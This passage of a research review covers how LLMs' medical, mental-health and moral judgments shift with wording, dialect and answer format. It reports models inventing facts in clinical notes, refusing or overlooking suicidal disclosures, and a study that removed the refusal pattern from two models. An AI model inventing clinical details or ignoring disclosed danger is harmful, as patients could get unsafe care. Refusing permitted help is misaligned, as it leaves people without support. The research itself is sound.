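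### Other explanations for the drop

The greater length of the patients' versions doesn't seem to matter. The drop in accuracy was 9.4 points in the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 in the longer half.

The lack of a numeric age explains a small part of the penalty. Nearly all the clinical versions state the age as a number, while about half of the patients' versions express it in words or only hint at it. Each patient's version without a number added 2.1 points to the penalty, but the penalty was still 8.5 points in the 299 cases where both patients' versions gave a number.

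The penalty also didn't grow with the number of new clinical details in the patients' versions, and it was 9.4 points in the 344 cases where neither patient's version had more than one. But this test counts the details without considering which diagnosis they suggest, and a single misleading one could do more harm than five irrelevant ones. In the 106 cases where both patients' versions stated the age as a number and had at most one new detail, the penalty was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.5, so the penalty in these cases could be as large as the overall one or much smaller.

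Models could also do better with the clinical voice because they have memorised the questions. MedQA has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training, and the clinical retellings look most like the originals. Singh and colleagues compared cases from MedQA's training portion, which developers are more likely to have used, with cases from its test portion. The penalty was 9.7 points on the training cases and 9.0 on the test cases. Since both portions are public and only 139 cases came from the test portion, this comparison rules out only a large effect of memorisation.

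As in the shopkeeper's case, Gemini sometimes copied the entire original text onto the end of a patient's story by mistake. On the 84 socioeconomic versions where this happened, the models were still 6.8 points less accurate than on the clinical versions, with an interval from 3.2 to 10.6. These 84 versions contained all the original facts, so something in the added story must have misled the models. However, they aren't a random sample, and their clinical versions may still have had the advantage of diagnostic terms.

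### Why the voice may not be the only cause

Singh and colleagues don't claim that register alone causes the penalty, because they produced the versions in different ways. Gemini wrote the clinical retellings at a temperature of 0.25 and the patients' retellings at 0.90. The higher temperature makes the writing looser, which may make it harder to interpret whoever is supposed to be speaking. The clinical retellings are also in the third person, while the patients' are in the first.

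Singh and colleagues leave for future work a control that uses a neutral paraphrase of each case, generated at a temperature of 0.90 and as long as the patient's version. This control could change the conclusion considerably, since Yang's team found that plain paraphrases of matching size accounted for most of the wording effects they tested.

The voices are artificial too. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". Few real patients talk like this. The three physicians rated the cultural voice 4.19 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.89 for the clinical one, but they agreed poorly with one another. Nobody from the communities portrayed checked the texts. The 9.6-point drop in accuracy therefore applies to these models and these retellings, and it could be larger or smaller for real patients.

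### Reasoning, ignoring the voice and rewriting

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies. The table leaves out Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model that often failed to follow the instructions for the more elaborate remedies, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above. The last column gives the penalty in percentage points.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Penalty |
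|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason and ignore the voice | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fill in a form and answer from it | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Add reasoning and medical tools to the form | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| Rewrite as a clinical note and answer from it | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

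Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by similar amounts in every voice, so it hardly changed the penalty. Telling a model to ignore the patient's language, health literacy and culture reduced the penalty slightly, but only by lowering accuracy in the clinical voice, without raising it in the patients' voices.

The form had fixed fields for details such as age, symptoms, test results and medicines. It halved the penalty, but only by making the answers worse in all three voices. It had no field for home remedies or exposures, and the instructions told the model to remove any mention of herbal tea. If a herbal tea had made someone ill, the form would have left out the cause. Adding medical calculators and a drug database produced the smallest penalty in the table but also the lowest accuracy, so a fix shouldn't be judged by the penalty alone.

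In rewriting, the model first turns the patient's account into a short clinical note. It is told to keep every symptom, number, medicine and finding, and to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. The same model then answers the question from the note without seeing the original account. With rewriting, the penalty fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy in the patients' voices rose by 3.9 points. In the shopkeeper's case, 8 of the 11 models now correctly diagnosed the cultural version, and 5 correctly diagnosed the socioeconomic version.

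Rewriting changed many answers in both directions, which this average doesn't show. Of every 100 answers to patients' versions, about 55 were correct before rewriting. Roughly 11 of those became wrong, and roughly 15 of the others became correct.

Some of the improvement came from giving the model the exam's original question sentence in the second step, since many of the patients' versions had reworded it. In the 207 cases where both patients' versions already contained the original sentence, rewriting reduced the penalty by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

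When patients told the story, rewriting and step-by-step reasoning both reached 58.6% accuracy. Rewriting leaves a smaller gap between the patient and clinical voices because reasoning also improves accuracy in the clinical voice. But reasoning lets patients keep their own account instead of having it replaced with a summary. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but haven't yet tested this.

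### What the rewritten notes get wrong

The models often added details, although their instructions prohibited it. Of the notes based on patients' versions, 34% stated an age that the patient hadn't given, typically about eight years off. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the patient's account appeared in 29% of the notes based on socioeconomic versions and 19% of those based on cultural ones, compared with 8% for the clinical voice. Many notes also included stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" when the patient had never mentioned allergies, which could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug.

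Twelve percent of the invented values matched the original exam text, so the models had sometimes memorized the question. The share of notes with invented values ranged from 5% for Gemma-3-12B to 39% for Ministral-8B. In a sample that Singh and colleagues checked more closely, each clinically important detail that was added lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 percentage point.

The notes also left out facts, keeping 96% of those in the clinical versions but only 84% in the socioeconomic versions and 81% in the cultural ones. In the detailed sample, these omissions accounted for all of the remaining drop in accuracy. The instructions excluded some useful evidence, including "who brought the patient in". In the shopkeeper's case this was his son, and a doctor who suspects dementia would want to know that the family had noticed a change.

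Singh and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep the patient's own words in view and that developers restrict notes to values found in the source. Software could check the numbers fairly easily, but a plausible, unsupported sentence about allergies would be harder to catch.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

Everyday vocabulary alone is probably not much of an obstacle. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes ChatGPT correctly interpreting "feels like pins and needles in my arms" as paraesthesia, the medical term for tingling. In the test by Shen, Wu and Yu, replacing clinical terms with lay ones rarely changed the urgency that GPT-5 and three other large models assigned to a case.

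The best evidence on full patient accounts comes from Auger and Scott's *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (2026). They simulated 1,000 patients with headache or facial pain who differed in seven traits, including medical vocabulary, fluency in English, how much they rambled and whether they were stoical or catastrophising. A simulated doctor asked each patient questions from a fixed script. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read each transcript and listed possible diagnoses, usually about five.

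When the transcript covered every relevant feature, GPT-5.2's list included the true diagnosis in 97.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini's did in 84.9%. There was no clinical version for comparison, so we can't tell how much the patient's way of speaking lowered accuracy. It could have lowered it by at most 2.5 points on average for GPT-5.2 and about 15 for GPT-5-mini. The task was also easier than Singh's in one respect, because a model got credit if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on its list.

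Missing facts did much more damage. When transcripts covered only a fifth of the features, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care in 42.9% of emergencies, up from 7.0% with complete histories. For GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. With recent models, patients may be at greater risk from leaving something out than from explaining everything in an unusual way.

Real users choose their own words and decide what to leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to get help with medical scenarios from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or from a source of their own choice. They concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment than with these chatbots, which date from 2024. The trial doesn't separate the effect of users' wording from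 that of omitted facts or misunderstood replies.

### Dialects, second languages and scripts

*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports steady diagnostic accuracy across ten languages and 4,917 cases. The languages included Czech, which accounts for about 1% of web pages, compared with 43% for English. But the comparison varied only the language of the cases, so it doesn't show whether accuracy drops when patients tell the story in their own voice.

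There is much less evidence on dialect in diagnosis. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and English influenced by Yoruba. The models had to decide whether each patient had COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia or neither.

| Model | Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba-inflected English |
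|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| N-ATLAS | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Llama's losses of three and four cases could easily be due to chance. N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages and accents, gave a different diagnosis for half of the cases when they were in Pidgin. Gabriel and Yusuf suspect that its training data contained mostly the formal Pidgin used in broadcasting rather than everyday Pidgin, but they didn't test this.

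Outside medicine, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models scored 7 to 20 points lower on general knowledge questions reworded in Singaporean or African American English. These figures cover only questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English. Rewording can only lower the score on those questions, so the figures exaggerate the effect of dialect.

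Translating into a dialect can also change the facts. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5-nano turned "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" into "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." In African American English, "done" can mark something as completed, so a reader might think the weight loss had stopped.

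The best recent evidence on people writing in a second language is about help with writing rather than diagnosis. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models and found that the least fluent requests received noticeably worse answers than the most fluent. The models imitated the vocabulary and style of the requests but didn't copy their spelling mistakes.

*Script Gap* uses larger samples and stronger models, though it measures triage rather than diagnosis. GPT-4o translated 453 health messages into Hindi, Telugu and four other languages, in both the native script and Roman letters. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 5.4 points lower on average when the same messages were in Roman letters. Claude's score fell by about 3 points.

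Restating the message first helped here too. On real messages to an Indian maternal health service, converting Roman letters to the native script raised GPT-4o's overall score from 75.9 to 80.1. But when GPT-4o converted every message and then reasoned about it before choosing a label, it recognised only 51.7% of the emergencies written in Roman letters, down from 64.3%. When it used this procedure only after first answering that it lacked enough information, it recognised 69.3% of them.

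## Do models notice danger that is expressed indirectly?

Someone who is thinking about suicide may not mention it. They may write instead that they are tired, that their family would cope without them or that they have finally sorted out their paperwork, and a model has to recognize that these remarks together may suggest a risk of suicide. This differs from the case of a patient who describes chest tightness in slang or plays it down, because that patient still mentions the symptom.

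### Open and oblique disclosures

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) calls suicidal thoughts explicit when a person states them directly, and implicit when the person conveys them through metaphor, sarcasm or other subtle cues. One of its implicit examples is "The world would be better off without me." Explicit thoughts aren't necessarily more severe than implicit ones. A person can openly express passive suicidal ideation, the clinical term for a wish to be dead without any thought of acting on it, while someone in much greater danger may only say goodbye.

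People can also disclose psychosis and danger to others explicitly or indirectly. "I think I'm having delusions" would be explicit, but few people say it during a psychotic episode, because a delusion seems true to the person who has it. They are more likely to say, as a plain fact, that the neighbours have been sending them signals. A person who may hurt a relative might describe a quarrel in which they "finally got some respect", without mentioning any wish to do harm.

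People also have reasons to be indirect. Song and colleagues point out that many people at risk avoid formal help because of stigma, and some surely fear being sent to hospital or frightening their family. They cite an older study of hospital patients who died by suicide, 78% of whom had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. A listener who waits for an explicit statement will therefore miss many people. A denial still isn't a warning sign in itself, because the figure leaves out all the patients who denied such thoughts and were in no danger.

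### Noticing a risk and naming it

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. Each therapist played several fictional clients. A client sent seven messages, each disclosing a new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past stay in a psychiatric hospital or past self-injury. The therapists worded these disclosures themselves, then marked whether each of the model's replies named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the client to say more.

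When the first message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the model acknowledged the risk with an estimated probability of 85%. When it disclosed past suicidal thoughts, the probability was only 27% (95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). The odds of an acknowledgment then rose by about 62% every two turns, which would raise the probability from 27% to roughly 60% by the seventh message.

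The model failed to acknowledge suicidal thoughts 73% of the time, but it often seems to have reacted to them without mentioning them. A reply counted as an acknowledgment only if it named the danger, so listing a crisis line was not enough. The odds that the model would give a specific resource were 27 times as high after a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts as after one of hopelessness. Judd and colleagues argue that failing to mention the thoughts could still make a vulnerable person feel that the model was playing down what they had said.

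The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the disclosures accumulated. For past self-injury, the probability of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. Judd and colleagues see this as withdrawal from the user, which they consider a hazard in itself. But every turn added a risk factor, so the decline could also come from the conversation getting longer. Seven messages about ordinary matters would have shown whether length alone produces the same trends.

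The gap between 85% and 27% also doesn't measure the effect of indirect wording, because the two disclosures differ in content and a therapist could phrase either one openly.

### Danger that shows in what people do

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, came closer to testing how models respond to indirect signs of danger. They began with 18 reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, including suicide, psychosis and violence. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios and wrote the user's messages, in which the signs of danger grew stronger in stages. Four models replied: GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a model popular for role play. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or did neither.

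Replies were generally worse at the early stages, when the signs were faint. From the first stage to the third, the share of helpful replies rose from 76% to 89% for GPT-5, from 44% to 64% for Gemma and from 36% to 46% for Llama, but stayed at 26% for Euryale.

In one conversation from a suicide scenario, the user described putting household accounts and documents in order for a relative. Gemma praised this as "a very practical thing to do" and offered quiet company. But when users in eating-disorder scenarios mentioned loose clothes or rings, weakness and feeling cold all the time, all four models pointed them towards professional help. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that the models recognised explicit medical symptoms but missed indirect signs of violence.

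The examples don't support that contrast very well. In the main example of violence, a teenager describes shoving her father, who hits a table and goes quiet, which is fairly direct. The eating disorder example is less direct, since it mentions a loose ring without naming the disorder. The subject may matter more than how directly the danger is expressed. Excluding neutral replies, the four models together helped in 77% of exchanges about depression and 66% of those about suicide, but only 45% of those about homicide.

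The scoring also relied on hindsight, because the judge, GPT-5-mini, read a description of the whole scenario, including the expected harm, while the models saw only the conversation so far. In an early message from an addiction scenario, a small child is delighted that the chatbot remembered her puppy's name and calls the chatbot her secret best friend. A judge that knows the child will become dependent on the chatbot can easily see a warning in that message. Every scenario led to harm, so a model that treated all conversations as emergencies would have scored well.

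### A crisis message that came and went

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard for people who disclose suicidal thoughts. According to heise online, it shows a banner that says "Help is available" and links to crisis lines. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how often this banner appeared in seven scenarios. As in the rest of the study, each scenario had 16 variants without laboratory data and 16 with it.

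| Scenario | Banner without laboratory data | Banner with laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, with a method in mind | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent, with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts under acute stress, with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 7 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
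| Suicidal thoughts linked to alcohol | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%), and it was no more common when the disclosure was more severe. It appeared in 17% of responses when the person had a method in mind and in 20% of the others.

In the first scenario, adding laboratory data to the same disclosure removed the banner entirely. This can't be random variation between runs, because all 16 responses agreed each time, even though the variants differed in other details. In the antidepressant scenario, however, the data made the banner more common, so the effect can't be explained only by test results making the message look like a routine question about a blood test.

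ChatGPT Health's written advice could be right even when the banner was missing. The main triage test included the scenario with passive suicidal thoughts and one about a first episode of psychosis. Across the two, the advice was not urgent enough in only 1 of 64 responses and too urgent in 11. ChatGPT Health therefore almost always recommended prompt care in the scenario with passive thoughts, yet the banner appeared in just 2 of 32 responses. The disclosure evidently affected the level of care the model recommended but usually did not trigger the banner.

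### Inattention, refusal and a clinician's protocol

Models can also respond badly when the disclosure is explicit. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts, nearly half of them from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and several small open models. GPT-5-nano checked each reply for 29 faults in five groups: inattention, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and unwarranted certainty.

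Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to the forum posts had at least one fault. Goel and colleagues attribute the risk mainly to replies that overlooked what the person had disclosed, and partly to refusals. Three models accounted for most of the refusals. The worst, Phi-4-mini, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection.

Telling the models what the posts contained did not reliably improve their replies, which suggests that failing to recognise suicidal thoughts was not their only problem. When the researchers added labels such as "loneliness" and "burdensomeness" to the forum posts, the models that had refused most often refused less, but the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 57%. On another collection, labels that identified self-harm halved the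 share of Gemma's replies that were inattentive, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccurate replies suggested irrelevant or unreliable sources of help, or more drastic steps than the post called for.

Giving the models a protocol that clinicians had helped to write worked much better. It covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, when to ask about immediate safety and how to direct someone to support. The protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection. With the labels added, it did so in all 24, and only 2% to 3% of replies to the forum posts were still faulty.

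Suppressing refusals made faulty replies more common. Goel and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies the refusal of harmful requests, and removed it from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models on a set of forum posts that included all those the models had refused. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but faulty replies rose from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama, and fewer replies named the risk of suicide or self-harm.

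The protocol's success calls for some caution. The same team produced the protocol and the scoring, and both reward similar behaviour, such as acknowledging the disclosure and staying within the limits of what a chatbot can do. The researchers also tested the protocol only on posts about suicide or self-harm, so the results don't show how it would affect ordinary conversations, such as one about a bad day at work. They also concede that their posts may not represent indirect expressions of distress.

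### What the developers have changed

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because an automatic classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. About a week later, Axios's *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which the company said followed safety guidelines more consistently.

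OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to GPT-5. The company had revised its written rules for model behaviour to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians also judged 52% fewer answers undesirable from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so for many answers there was no agreed standard for a model to meet.

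A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier hints of despair, even if those hints came in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT on such sequences and giving it "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

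Anthropic also tests Claude on single messages about suicide and self-harm. It describes users' intentions as often ambiguous, which makes the right answer hard to define even for the people who write the test.

Recent chatbots seem to handle direct statements of danger fairly reliably. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), simulated users opened with statements that ranged from a wish never to wake up to an announcement of intent. If a reply didn't refer the user to help, the user made another statement of similar severity, up to a total of five. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation.

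Models may still miss danger when a user hints at it later in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives examples from simulated conversations with a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in her first message and asked about her safety. Later in a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape through death as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. These are single transcripts, so they can't show how often each model recognises or misses the risk.

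### The cost of false alarms

Most people who say that an exam is killing them are complaining about the exam. If a chatbot answers every dark joke or weary remark with a crisis line number, it stops being useful to people who want to vent, and it may discourage people who are struggling from speaking up.

Song and colleagues' experiment shows how large this problem can be. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini three instructions for deciding whether a post was suicidal. One asked for a balanced professional judgment, one told the model to treat a post as harmless by default while watching for indirect signs, and one told it to flag a post whenever it was in doubt. The table shows false-alarm rates calculated from their published scores.

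| Model and instruction | Implicit suicidal posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5, harmless by default | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, flag if in doubt | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, harmless by default | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, flag if in doubt | 98% | 54% |

GPT-5 caught nearly all the posts that expressed danger indirectly, but only when it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini caught almost as many with few false alarms, so a model can detect most indirect danger without flagging most harmless posts.

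The test was probably easier than detecting risk in real life, because language models wrote all the implicit posts and the harmless ones came from a general forum for teenagers. Posts counted as suicidal or harmless according to the forum they came from, so some of the "false alarms" may have been posts by teenagers who were at risk.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when real danger is rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or 500 in a million, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector as good as GPT-4o-mini with the balanced instruction would catch about 470 of those 500, but it would also flag more than 60,000 other messages from the same million. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because requests for recipes and code are easier to dismiss than teenagers' posts. Still, OpenAI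 acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

OpenAI also checked whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. This is reassuring about typical chats, but a few jokes mistaken for real danger would hardly affect the average, and OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate.

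Researchers disagree on what counts as a false alarm. The labelling rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, count "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" as suicidal only if other signs accompany it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* uses an almost identical sentence, by itself, as an example of passive suicidal ideation. If a chatbot responded to that sentence alone with a crisis line, the response would be a false alarm by the first standard but correct by the second. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of AI companies and other organisations, reports that the industry hasn't agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or respond to them appropriately.

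When a remark is ambiguous, a chatbot can ask about it instead of ignoring it or treating it as an emergency. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. An unnecessary question may be awkward, but it is much less disruptive than a mistaken emergency response.

Chatbots often fail to ask about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 90 conversations with simulated users who varied in their level of risk and in how openly they spoke. According to an automatic judge whose ratings agreed well with those of experienced clinicians, in half of the conversations the chatbot failed to establish, when it should have, whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. The scoring classed a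 missed risk as potentially very harmful and a false alarm or needless question as a minor fault.

The simulated users were not always as open or as guarded as the researchers intended. Clinicians who read the conversations rated how much the user disclosed, and their ratings matched the instructions given to the simulated user only 36.5% of the time. Bentley and colleagues are therefore less confident that their benchmark properly represents guarded users, whose danger is the hardest to detect.

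## Does wording change moral, legal and other judgments too?

Medical advice might be unusually sensitive to wording, since one misplaced detail can change how urgent a case is. Moral dilemmas are a good comparison because a researcher can keep the facts the same and reverse only the question. Some studies also gave the same dilemmas to ordinary people.

### Saying no and doing nothing

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a study in which language models tended to say no whichever way a question was worded. In the article's example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If you would rather help, you should say yes when asked whether you would leave the call and no when asked whether you would stay on it.

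Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of four experiments, they gave the models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In questions about helping others, people chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

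The models were also biased towards answering "no". The researchers used everyday conflicts based on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and asked both whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media, people's yes and no answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the version trained only to continue text and the one with extra training on data from psychology experiments showed neither. In Llama, at least, the training that turns a model into a chatbot seems to have introduced the biases.

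Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Answers that consistently favor ending the deer's suffering would be yes to asking the friend in the first version and no to stopping the friend in the second. If a model answers no both times, the friend kills the deer only in the second version, so the outcome depends on what would happen if the driver did nothing.

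| Model | No to both versions | Yes to both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

A model that was merely undecided should say yes to both wordings about as often as it says no to both. Claude's inconsistent answers nearly all favour inaction, so indecision can't explain them, though it could easily explain Grok's and GPT-4o's.

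These rates are also higher than a random set of dilemmas would produce, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which five simulated moral philosophers disagreed. Their eight main models answered no to both versions in 30% of those dilemmas, compared with 17% in a random sample of the full pool. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

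In each of these dilemmas, answering "no" also means doing nothing, so a model biased towards the word "no" would seem to favour inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias in older models, which tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

### The answer format

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated models' bias toward the words "yes" and "no" from their moral judgments. The study ran 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether the model opposed it. Huang also reversed the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

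With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's support for the same course of action differed by 91 percentage points depending on whether supporting it meant answering "yes" or "no". The choice of word accounted for 70 of those points, and the position of the answer accounted for the other 21. Claude tended to answer "no" and to choose the last option, but showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. The estimate comes from fewer complete sets of answers than Huang had planned, but the effect is too large to dismiss. Switching reasoning on reduced the difference by 70 points.

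Reversing a yes-or-no question moved GPT-5.6-Luna's answers by only 8 points, which could be chance. But with neutral labels, the model showed a 42-point bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It would have ranked among the most consistent models in a test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose".

Much of this trouble disappeared when the models stated their decisions in their own words. They gave a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and these decisions agreed well with their separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, so the answer format had distorted a fairly stable judgment. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' choices.

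A constant bias towards "no" doesn't explain the medical results. Those studies mostly kept the question the same and changed the patient's message, so the bias would affect both versions.

### Retelling a quarrel

A person's account of a quarrel is a closer parallel to a patient's message. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

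| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| A short remark that blames or defends the narrator | 10.8% |
| A first-person retelling without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| A third-person retelling | 27.3% |

The 8.3% noise rate counts every unedited post on which any of three repeated runs differed. Two runs would disagree on about 5.5% of posts, so even the trivial edits may have had a slight effect.

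Most of the large effect in the last two rows must come from something other than narrative perspective, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute it to perspective. The original posts were already in the first person, yet retelling them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Moving to the third person added only 6 percentage points. Other possible causes include the loss of the forum's jargon, the new closing question ("Am I at fault?") and the amount of rewriting. A plain paraphrase of the whole post, with its jargon intact, would have helped to separate these.

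The short remarks had smaller effects. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, and adding a denial such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When that line replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

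A sycophantic model should have excused him. The models seem instead to have treated his self-defence as a sign of guilt, much as Birdwell's doctors discounted the symptoms of a histrionic patient. Other people's opinions are a different matter, because they add content. (*BayesBench* also has narrators who concede fault or defend themselves.)

Moving the instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message (where developers put standing instructions) changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because it comes from 100 posts with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the hardest to change.

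When the models received a post without a request for a verdict, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% with one, and often offered sympathy and practical advice. A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may therefore get a kinder answer than these experiments suggest.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas, with reasoning on and off. The verdicts differed in only 6 of the 100 comparisons. But ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Madur also wrote the two versions in each pair to mean the same thing, whereas Gemini's retellings changed several features at once.

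### Adding emotion to a dilemma

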